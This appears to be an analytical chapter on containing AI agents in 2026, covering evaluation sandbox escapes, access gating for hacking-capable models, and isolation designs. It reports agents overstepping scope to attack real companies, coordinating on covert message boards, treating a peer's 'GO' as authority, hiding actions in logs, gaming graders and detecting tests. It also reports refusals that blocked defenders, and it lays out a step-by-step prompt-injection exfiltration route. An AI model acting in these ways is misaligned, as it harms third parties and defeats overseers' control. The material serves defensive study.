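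Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5, in 9 of its 43 runs. The other two came from one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none in a combined 44 runs. Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs, but with so few runs the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Even that range is too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. Babcock and colleagues had wanted containers to prevent this kind of signalling between experiments.

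Willison (2026) found the result unsurprising because, as he rightly notes, nothing restricted the agents' network access. The agents' behaviour is more interesting than the missing barrier, because AISI had accepted the same risk with earlier models and admits it did not revisit the decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced. AISI had also not told the agents to leave real people alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

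Some prompts mistakenly banned the agent from the network it needed for the intended solution, which made the task impossible within the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model tried to attack the forbidden network in 7 of the 10 Mythos 5 runs with this mistake. Impossible tasks explain only part of the problem, because agents also exceeded their scope in some runs with correct instructions.

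Mythos 5 had described its human targets as "personas", so it may have thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this in a simulation. They took the summary of its work that the model had written just before the attack, inserted up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real outsider, and let the model continue. They also asked it directly about the situation.

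With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every sample. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would cause real harm, so missing information can't be the whole explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model justifies its approach with a bad argument. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Such reasoning also makes monitoring harder, because a monitor that reads it may accept the excuse.

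### What an agent can infer from inside

A boundary that stops an agent from acting on the outside world may still let it learn about that world. In AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox whose only outside network access was through internal relays to language models. They asked it to find out as much as it could about how and why they had deployed it.

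The agent used traces in its environment to identify AISI by name, infer an employee's full name, and work out much of the cloud system it was running on. It also reconstructed a timeline of AISI's research from the names of over a thousand models. The researchers hardened the sandbox after each round, but the agent repeatedly recovered the same information by other means.

This test measured the agent's ability, since the researchers had told it to investigate. The result is still a problem for the proposal that developers could make boxing easy by removing every clue about people and computers. AISI points out that an empty environment is also a clue that the agent is in a test. The information the agent found could also help an agent that wanted to escape, because knowing an operator's name could help it persuade that operator.

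The access matrix cannot restrict what an agent infers from files it is allowed to read. An administrator can deny an agent the staff directory, but if a settings file the agent needs contains a username, the agent may deduce the person's name from it.

### What the rates leave unknown

Siren's designers built every scenario to be tempting, so its rates do not show how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its searches for misbehaviour in simulated settings, which deliberately look for failures. Estimating a real frequency would also require knowing how often ordinary work presents such a temptation, which Siren does not measure. If one task in 10,000 did, and the agent gave in 1% of the time, one task in a million would end in misuse, or ten a day for a service that handles ten million tasks daily. The behaviour does also occur outside simulations.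 Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems during tests.

The results also do not carry over to later models. Misaligned use fell at least sixteenfold between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, and it could presumably rise again in a later version. Anthropic now runs Siren on each new Claude model before deployment, which is the right response. But the tests may become less informative if models get better at recognising them. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their simulated continuation of the attack because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Earlier in the year, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had built simulated work in an AI laboratory that four older models could not reliably distinguish from real use.

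An agent that behaves well only when it recognises a test could score zero on Siren and still be dangerous. Evidence that this affects current models is growing. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic offers little estimate of how much this changed the model's behaviour. In a small, tentative experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate then fell from 34% of runs to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%.

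Models that suspect a test do not always behave better, though. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for, correctly or incorrectly, changed its results substantially. This fits AISI's findings. A model that believes it is in a hacking exercise may treat a real person as part of the exercise, while one that believes someone is checking its conduct will be careful. A test of propensity can therefore make a model look either safer or less safe than it is, and the testers may not know which.

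Newer models attacked far less often in AISI's and Anthropic's studies of the July incident, but the two organisations disagree about why. Anthropic suggests that better training contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were cautious because they recognised an evaluation. Both explanations fit the same test scores, but models that are cautious only when they recognise an evaluation could behave quite differently in use.

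### Why stating the rules helps

Adding six rules to the prompt made agents reach outside the boundary up to 96% less often, which suggests that much of this behavior came from misunderstanding. A model with broad authority over a machine and orders to search thoroughly could reasonably think that it was allowed to use anything it could open. One rule was to stop and say so when the task needed something the model had not received. The reporting tool helped in a similar way, by giving the agent an alternative to exploiting a weakness or abandoning the task.

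Siren can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall", because Anthropic weakened every boundary on purpose and never compared the rules with a sound one. According to 杨, Anthropic cautions that these measures do not replace a properly configured sandbox.

A stated rule works only if the model follows it. When Järviniemi and colleagues added an explicit order not to attack to the 16 pieces of evidence, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 samples and attacked in the other three. The model had attacked every time without the order, so the order greatly reduced attacks, but a firewall that let through three of every 25 forbidden connections would be defective. The model might have obeyed more often if the order had appeared in the operator's own instructions instead of in a summary of earlier work.

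An enforced boundary does not depend on what the model believes about the situation. Better hacking skills can help a model get past it, but they don't by themselves make the model less willing to follow a rule. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. It reports that training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, while the potential damage keeps growing. Stated rules reduce only the likelihood, so to limit the damage, a company has to restrict what the agent can reach. AISI (2026) now holds that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected."

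The retailer should write the rules today, which it can do at almost no cost, and give the agent a way to report faults. If an agent reports an exposed folder instead of using it, the retailer can fix the sandbox so that no later model can use the folder, even one that would have tried.

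## Access gating and containment in deployed systems

Companies that sell AI models have to choose restrictions before anyone knows everything the models can do. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each built models so good at hacking that they restricted who could use them. Anthropic also published an account of how it isolates its agents and where the isolation failed.

### Access through an online service

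A developer that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can offer structured access, in which customers use the model only through an interface the developer controls. The developer can refuse or log requests, cut off customers, and tighten the rules later. It loses all these options once it publishes the weights.

The interface can be much narrower than a chat window. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes Claude Security, a product that has used a restricted model since August to look for flaws in a customer's code. The customer chooses the code and receives a list of flaws with severity ratings and suggested repairs, but never writes a prompt for the restricted model. Anthropic argues that the risk is highest when a malicious user can steer a model directly.

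This arrangement blocks most methods of elicitation, since the customer can't reword the request, add tools or train the model further. The output could still be harmful. Anthropic intends the product for code that customers own, but a thief could submit stolen code, and nothing in the code itself proves who owns it.

Limiting a system to a fixed kind of output is also too restrictive for open-ended work such as investigating a break-in. For such work, developers use trusted-user programmes, which check who customers are and relax some safeguards for those who pass.

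### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company did not plan to release publicly. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

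Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model defensively, for example to search their own code or stage attacks on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, after which it would charge $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

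Outsiders gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model on the day it was announced. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that they belonged to a private chat group and that one of them worked as a contractor for Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online location using information from an earlier leak at another company. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that they used the contractor's credentials and gave the model harmless tasks. They reportedly still had access about two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. Anthropic could end this breach by cutting off the credentials, but that would not stop someone who had stolen the model's weights.

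David Lindner, a corporate security chief whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The arithmetic supports him. If each of 2,000 people has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one doing so is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%. Lindner also concluded that China must already have gained access, but that doesn't follow from the fact that one chat group, which included a contractor, got in.

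Even perfect access controls on Mythos Preview would not have kept its capability restricted for long. A month after the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public, with safeguards.

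The partners still used their head start well, finding more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). But the flaws remained a risk until they were repaired, and Anthropic reported that checking, disclosing and repairing them had become the bottleneck. It admitted about 150 more organisations to the project that month, many of them in power, water and healthcare.

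### One model behind two gates

On 9 June Anthropic released the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers that blocked most hacking-related requests, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a few trusted partners with fewer safeguards.

Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both versions to all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). An access rule can only use facts that the system records about each user, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everybody.

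The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that they had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an attack. Anthropic then found that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but comparing a gated model with weaker ones is a good way to test whether the gate protects anything.

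Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first.

### Anthropic's tiers for vetted users

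In October Anthropic replaced its single level of trusted access with three. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the terms:

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and building the tools for them | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
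| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data. Members of Project Glasswing move to the Specialized tier.

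The limits on the number of users partly answer Lindner's objection. With the same one-in-1,000 chance per person, an organisation with 25 users has about a 2.5% chance of a leak. But the limit applies to each organisation separately, so 100 such organisations would together have 2,500 users and about a 92% chance of at least one leak.

Organisations in the upper two tiers must also confirm that they carry out background checks and control outgoing network traffic. The network requirement adds containment to an access-gating programme, which is sensible because these customers use the models with the fewest safeguards. However, customers build the network controls and vouch for them themselves, so the quality of the controls will vary.

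By November, the newest restricted model was Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the model again shares its underlying model with a public version, Fable 5.2. Anthropic keeps customers' data from Mythos models for 30 days by default to look for misuse.

### OpenAI's programme for cyber defenders

OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. The first participants had to follow OpenAI's ordinary usage policies, including bans on data theft and unauthorised testing. In April it began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that the risk depends on the user as well as the model, and that a company should not decide arbitrarily who gets to defend themselves. It therefore favours identity checks and objective criteria that computers can apply,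 whereas Anthropic had begun by choosing its partners.

OpenAI also cites elicitation as a reason not to wait for one future threshold, because people were already getting more out of existing models with better harnesses and more computation.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) describes three levels of access and illustrates them with a known software flaw. The public version of GPT-5.5 refuses to write a program that exploits the flaw. For a vetted defender, the same model writes the program and tests it on a practice system. At the highest level, GPT-5.5-Cyber will also run the attack against a live system the user names. The system's name doesn't show whether the user has permission to attack it, so OpenAI relies on vetting users correctly and monitoring what they do.

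GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly more permissive than GPT-5.5, not more skilled, so the public model had nearly the same hacking ability. Only its refusals and classifiers kept the public from using that ability, and a person with a good enough jailbreak could use it without applying to the programme.

In August, OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. OpenAI recommends Blue, which offers its general models with adjusted safeguards, as the starting point for most defenders. Red adds models trained for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) gives the share of advanced hacking-related requests that each version answered in testing:

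| Version | Requests answered |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as the public gets it | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, through Daybreak Blue | 2% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, through Daybreak Red | 95% |

For this kind of request, the lower tier changes almost nothing. Axios describes Blue as removing the safeguards around the model, so the remaining refusals probably come from the model's own training. Blue may still help with routine defensive work, which the test didn't cover.

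OpenAI took a similar approach to its next model, Astra. It planned to offer the model's most advanced hacking abilities first to a group of testers and then through Daybreak Blue. The company has also promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months, intended for users including local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Subsidies matter because a small water company may pass every identity check and still be unable to pay for the model.

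### When the gate keeps defenders out

Gating hindered Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, when it investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. It wanted AI models to analyse a record of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis meant submitting large numbers of real attack commands, which the commercial models' safeguards blocked because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable and that they refused a large part of the work.

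Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days and did not send the stolen credentials in the record outside the company. Hugging Face recommends that other defenders choose and test such a model before they need it. The company does not argue against safeguards on commercial models.

Diana Kelley, a security chief quoted in SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026), overstated the problem when she complained that no leading AI company offered a verified route for people investigating an incident. OpenAI's programme already covered malware analysis, but OpenAI (2026) reports adding Hugging Face only after the attack on it. That attack lasted a few days, so even Anthropic's current target of deciding within two days would be slow for a company that applied after discovering an attack.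 Defenders need to enrol in advance, and most won't think to until something goes wrong.

Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, propose a federal strategy of differential access, which would give defenders better access to powerful models than other people get. The strategy would cover government agencies, their contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. Project Glasswing and Daybreak are private versions of this, but a company can change its membership rules at any time and chooses members partly from the customers it has or wants. A federal list could prioritize the organizations whose failure would hurt the most people.

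Any such list leaves somebody out. Hugging Face is neither an agency nor, on most definitions, critical infrastructure, so the company whose troubles prompted the proposal might not have qualified. A longer list is fairer but harder to police. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will eventually need the most advanced tools, and access granted that widely will leak. Leaks may be acceptable if the purpose of restricting access is to give defenders a few months to repair their systems before open-weight models catch up. They would not be acceptable for a capability that nobody could defend against, such as help with designing a new pathogen, because defenders could do little with the extra time.

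### Three ways of isolating an agent

Vetting customers does nothing to limit the damage if an approved customer's agent makes a mistake. In May 2026 Anthropic described how it contains the agents in three of its products:

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | What limits the damage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai, a chat service | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | The user's own files are out of reach, and the container's files last for one session | The agent has no lasting workspace |
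| Claude Code, for programmers | The user's computer, in a sandbox | The agent can write only in its workspace and has no network access unless the user allows it | The user must understand the commands they approve |
| Claude Cowork, for office work | A virtual machine on the user's computer | The code sees only the folders the user selects, and passwords stay outside | The company's security software can't see inside |

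Claude Code originally had no sandbox and asked for permission before each command, file change and network connection. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since perhaps 93% of the requests were harmless. After Anthropic added the sandbox, the number of requests fell by 84%. The agent can now do most of its work without asking permission because the sandbox limits what it can damage.

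Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they interrupted the agent more often. They were watching the work as a whole instead of judging each step. Watching the whole may be a better use of their time, though doing so gets harder as agents write longer commands and work in teams.

Outsiders also reported three flaws in the permission system that let code run at the start of a session, before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In one, Claude Code read a project's settings, which could contain commands, as it started up. This broke Anderson's rule that the system must always invoke the check. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user agrees before reading such settings.

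A later exercise showed why a user's approval is weak evidence of safety. A researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting in a prompt that looked like routine work but also contained an instruction to send a file of passwords to an outside address. The agent sent the file in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's safeguards check for actions that conflict with what the user wants, and here the user appeared to have asked for the transfer. Blocking the outgoing connection or keeping the password file out of the agent's reach would have prevented the transfer, no matter who was to blame.

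Stronger isolation can make a product less reliable. Cowork's agent at first ran entirely inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the program that directs the agent out of the virtual machine, but any code the agent executes still runs inside it. Anthropic considers the loss of security minimal because the virtual machine still limits which files and networks that code can reach.

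### Data that left through an approved destination

The most instructive failure also involved Cowork. Its sandbox blocked outgoing traffic except to a short list of approved destinations, which had to include Anthropic's own service because the agent can't work without it. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this exception to steal files:

1. The attacker gets a file with hidden instructions into the user's workspace. The file also contains a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account.
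2. The agent reads the file and follows the instructions, which tell it to collect other files from the workspace.
3. It sends them to Anthropic's file-storage service with the attacker's key.
4. The sandbox checks the destination, finds it on the approved list and lets the traffic through.
5. The files arrive in the attacker's account.

The sandbox worked as designed. Its designers had thought of the list of approved destinations as a set of safe places, but Anthropic now suggests treating each entry as a "capability grant" (in the older sense of "capability", a kind of permission). Approving a destination gives the agent every function it can reach there, under any account it has a key for. Anthropic had approved one destination so that the agent could consult a model, but this also let the agent upload files to strangers.

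The retailer has the same problem with its package registry. It approved the registry so that its coding agent could download packages, but many registries also let people publish them. If the agent came across somebody's publishing key, it could put customer records in a new package and publish it at the approved address. The retailer's access matrix has separate entries for downloading and publishing, but a firewall that checks only the destination would allow both.

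Long lists of approved destinations are hard to manage. Twenty destinations with 30 functions each amount to 600 permissions, and the owner of a destination can add more functions without telling anybody.

Anthropic fixed the problem by checking more than the address. A program inside the virtual machine now inspects traffic to Anthropic's service and passes only requests that carry that machine's own temporary key, so an attacker's key no longer works. The retailer could do something similar by allowing only downloads from the registry. Somebody would still have to review each approved service and decide which functions the task needs.

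Anthropic found that standard components, such as the virtual machine, held up well, and that the failures were in the parts it had written itself. Standard components have been through years of attacks and repairs, which is a good reason for the retailer to buy a well-tested sandbox instead of building one. It will still have to write the list of approved destinations.

### Limits on outgoing bandwidth

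Lampson's idea of limiting the rate of a leak suits a model's weights, because they take up so much space. A data centre can apply it to all outgoing traffic. For a model with N weights of b bits each and a limit of r bits per second, the time is

T = N × b / r

Assume a private model with 744 billion weights, the size that Forkast gives for GLM-5.2, stored at 16 bits each. That makes about 11.9 trillion bits. The table compares an ordinary fast connection of one billion bits per second with a limit of one million:

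| What a thief wants to send | Size | At one billion bits per second | At one million bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full weights | 1,488 gigabytes | 3.3 hours | 138 days |
| The weights compressed to 4 bits each | 372 gigabytes | 50 minutes | 34 days |
| One million customer records of 100 bytes | 100 megabytes | 0.8 seconds | 13 minutes |
| A 256-bit encryption key | 32 bytes | Almost no time | Less than a thousandth of a second |

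The limit makes a theft that could finish overnight take a month or more, whether the thief is a person or the model, and however intelligent either is. Somebody still has to notice the traffic during that time, and the model must not be able to alter the device that enforces the limit.

The limit also has to be high enough to serve customers. One million bits per second is 10.8 gigabytes a day, enough for about 2.7 million answers of 1,000 tokens at four bytes per token. A service 100 times as busy would need a limit 100 times as high, and a thief who could use all of it could copy the full weights in 33 hours. A large developer would do better to limit each group of servers separately and to allow the machines that hold the weights to send out only answers.

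As with covert channels, a bandwidth limit does little to protect small secrets. It would not have stopped the theft of the retailer's records, and the code and methods behind a model may also be small enough to leak quickly. It also does not stop an employee from carrying out a disk, or a competitor from training another model on the model's answers. Nor does it do much against harmful answers and commands, which need very little bandwidth.

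### What each did about unforeseen capabilities

Gating limits who can draw out a capability, including one the developer doesn't know about. Only the partners, and the few people who got in through the contractor, could discover what else Mythos Preview could do. But Anthropic restricted the model because tests had already revealed its hacking ability, and without that result it might well have released the model to everyone. Structured access does at least let a developer respond after release. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from all customers on the day the government's order arrived.

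Containment limits where a capability's effects can go, even if every test missed the capability. It failed in the Cowork case because the designers didn't foresee a use of their own service. The failure involved no hidden ability, since uploading a file is ordinary for an agent. Engineers can investigate unforeseen uses of a service more easily than unforeseen abilities in a model, because only the service has a list of functions they can check.

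Neither access gating nor containment measures what a model can do. A list of approved users shows who has access, and a firewall's log shows what tried to leave. An empty log might mean that the agent cannot get out, or only that it has not tried.

Trusted-user programmes could still help developers measure what their models can do. Members are skilled, work on real problems and face the fewest refusals, so they are likely to be among the first to find an ability that the developer's testers missed. Developers could require members to report surprising results and could search stored records for others. However, Anthropic lets some customers opt out of data storage, and it would depend entirely on what those customers chose to report.

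## Boundary failures at AI laboratories in 2026

Between July and September 2026, the public learned that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot had reached the internet from tests meant to keep them off it. In most of these cases, somebody had left a connection open by mistake. In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents found their own way out of the test and broke into Hugging Face.

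### From a shared package service to Hugging Face

OpenAI runs its agents' code in sandboxes during training and testing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of these sandboxes gave agents no internet access and no way to communicate with each other. The agents still had to install software, so OpenAI let them use a package service on its own network. That service could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many sandboxes used the same credential for it, according to OpenAI's technical report.

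On 8 May an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried to reach them through the package service, failed, and left a file there as a side effect. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking other agents for a file it lacked. Agents soon found such notes and added their own, using the service as a message board. They did not need to hack anything, because the shared credential let them write where others could read.

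By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity around then. On 26 June, agents in a hacking test gained administrator rights over the service, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the alert to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

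The run continued until the agents' traffic crashed the service late on 4 July. OpenAI then found the break-in, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over the next two days it removed the shared credential from new work, blocked the vulnerable routes it knew about and restricted what agents could request. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, which the leaders of the response did not yet realise was important. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

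By the end of 8 July, agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet, both through the same service. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed publicly, and posted them on the board. From 11 to 13 July, agents used such credentials together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories. Agents also broke into OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator rights over a group of machines there.

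OpenAI's monitoring detected the internal activity on 19 July, 11 days after agents regained internet access and 54 days after they first gained it. By then, Hugging Face had cut off the intruders and disclosed the attack.

### Why the repair did not last

The repair fixed particular flaws but kept the arrangement that had made them dangerous. Every sandbox could still reach the same service, and that service could reach the internet, so an agent needed only one more flaw in the service to reach the internet itself.

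The agents did not need to exploit a flaw to create the new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that permission to install packages was enough, because the service did not hide one user's activity from another. Removing the shared credential was sensible, but the agents still had what Lampson called a storage channel. An administrator could have applied least privilege perfectly and still left that channel open. NIST's control on covert-channel analysis is aimed at this kind of problem.

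The model had also changed. OpenAI reports that it trained the model behind the new board's agents while the first board and the first internet route existed. During a training run that contributed to this model, attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common and training reinforced them. Unauthorised communication between agents also increased. Babcock and colleagues wanted operators to be able to restore a container's hardware to a clean state after each test. OpenAI did roughly that with the package service, but rebuilding a server does not remove what a model learned while the server was leaking.

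### Twelve hundred agents

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents behaved. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. But of 533 agents already active on the board before the attack, over 90% joined it quickly, though some may have taken part only briefly.

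In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way.

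OpenAI's first account, in July, described the attack as an attempt to obtain test solutions, but METR concludes that the main motive was to learn how the grader worked. Most of the agents had already worked out the secret by cheating, but they had read online that a grader would also check how they obtained it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have raised any agent's score.

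Agents that communicate are much more likely to get through several barriers. Suppose an escape requires finding three separate flaws, and any one agent has a 1% chance of finding each. A lone agent would find all three one time in a million. If 1,200 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them finds all three is about 0.12%. If they share their discoveries, the chance that the group finds all three is above 99.99%. Real searches are not independent like this, but METR found that the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own task to get information for the others.

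The agents also treated each other's messages as permission. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on as if somebody had authorised the attack. Neither agent had any rights over Hugging Face's servers, so neither had any authority to pass on. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) recommends that authority should only narrow as one agent delegates to the next. A check at Hugging Face could enforce that rule for valid credentials, but not against an intruder who bypasses the check. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others.

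### How much the investigators could see

OpenAI set the period that METR could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the events of May and most of the break-in at OpenAI itself. The agreed questions also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could not run the main model or look through OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. METR states that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

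The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. That model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

The agents had also disguised some of their actions in the record, in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%). The disguises that METR found were small and obvious tests of the method, but a successful one would be harder to find. For this reason, Babcock and colleagues had asked for containers that give the system no control over its logs.

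The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, since the investigators could check the board against the transcripts. After tracing 100 random messages, they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. But many transcripts had gaps, so the transcripts recorded only a little over 90% of that activity. The explanations of motive depend more on the AI's interpretation and deserve less confidence.

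### Connections that somebody left open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

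In the first incident, the fictional company that Claude was meant to attack shared its name with a real one. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In the second, Mythos 5 published a malicious package to a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

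Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor guide to how Claude behaves when it finds an open connection, because most of the runs may not have had one. The search was also incomplete, and in August Anthropic found transcripts it had missed, including a fourth incident from January. In its later assessment, Anthropic reports that it then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

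In that assessment, Anthropic also revised its view of the cause. In July, it had called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than an alignment failure, because Claude had said it was in a simulation. Anthropic now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards concluding that they were in a simulation, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued the attack when Anthropic replayed parts of the run. Anthropic still thinks proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

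Other developers had similar failures at Irregular. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that one of Meta's models broke into another company after a testing error gave it internet access. OpenAI learned in late July that its models had also reached the internet from an Irregular test whose fictional target again shared a name with a real domain. Google confirmed that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May, according to a news report that Willison quotes. Google said the model stopped each time it found that the systems were real.

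These cases are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because four developers used the same testing company and may have run into the same mistake. They do show how a supplier's error can spread. Each developer could have caught it by trying to reach the internet from inside the test environment before starting the test. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked who authorises tests with reduced safeguards. A developer that switches off a model's refusals should need better evidence than usual that the container works.

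The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment, researchers say* describes how the open-weight model Kimi K3 got out of a sandbox during a test by the security firm Frontier Security. The sandbox let some outside traffic through, and the model used this to copy the answers from a public website. The case did not involve Irregular or an attack. Frontier blamed both the sandbox and the model's lack of restraint. The sandbox came from a testing tool made by AISI, which replied that users have to configure the tool for their own needs. 衡宇 (2026), in *Kimi K3也失控了…学霸AI逃离沙箱只为找答案*, reports that Frontier said it had used the default settings. If so, AISI may be right that configuring the tool was Frontier's job, but leaving a connection open is still a bad default for a sandbox.

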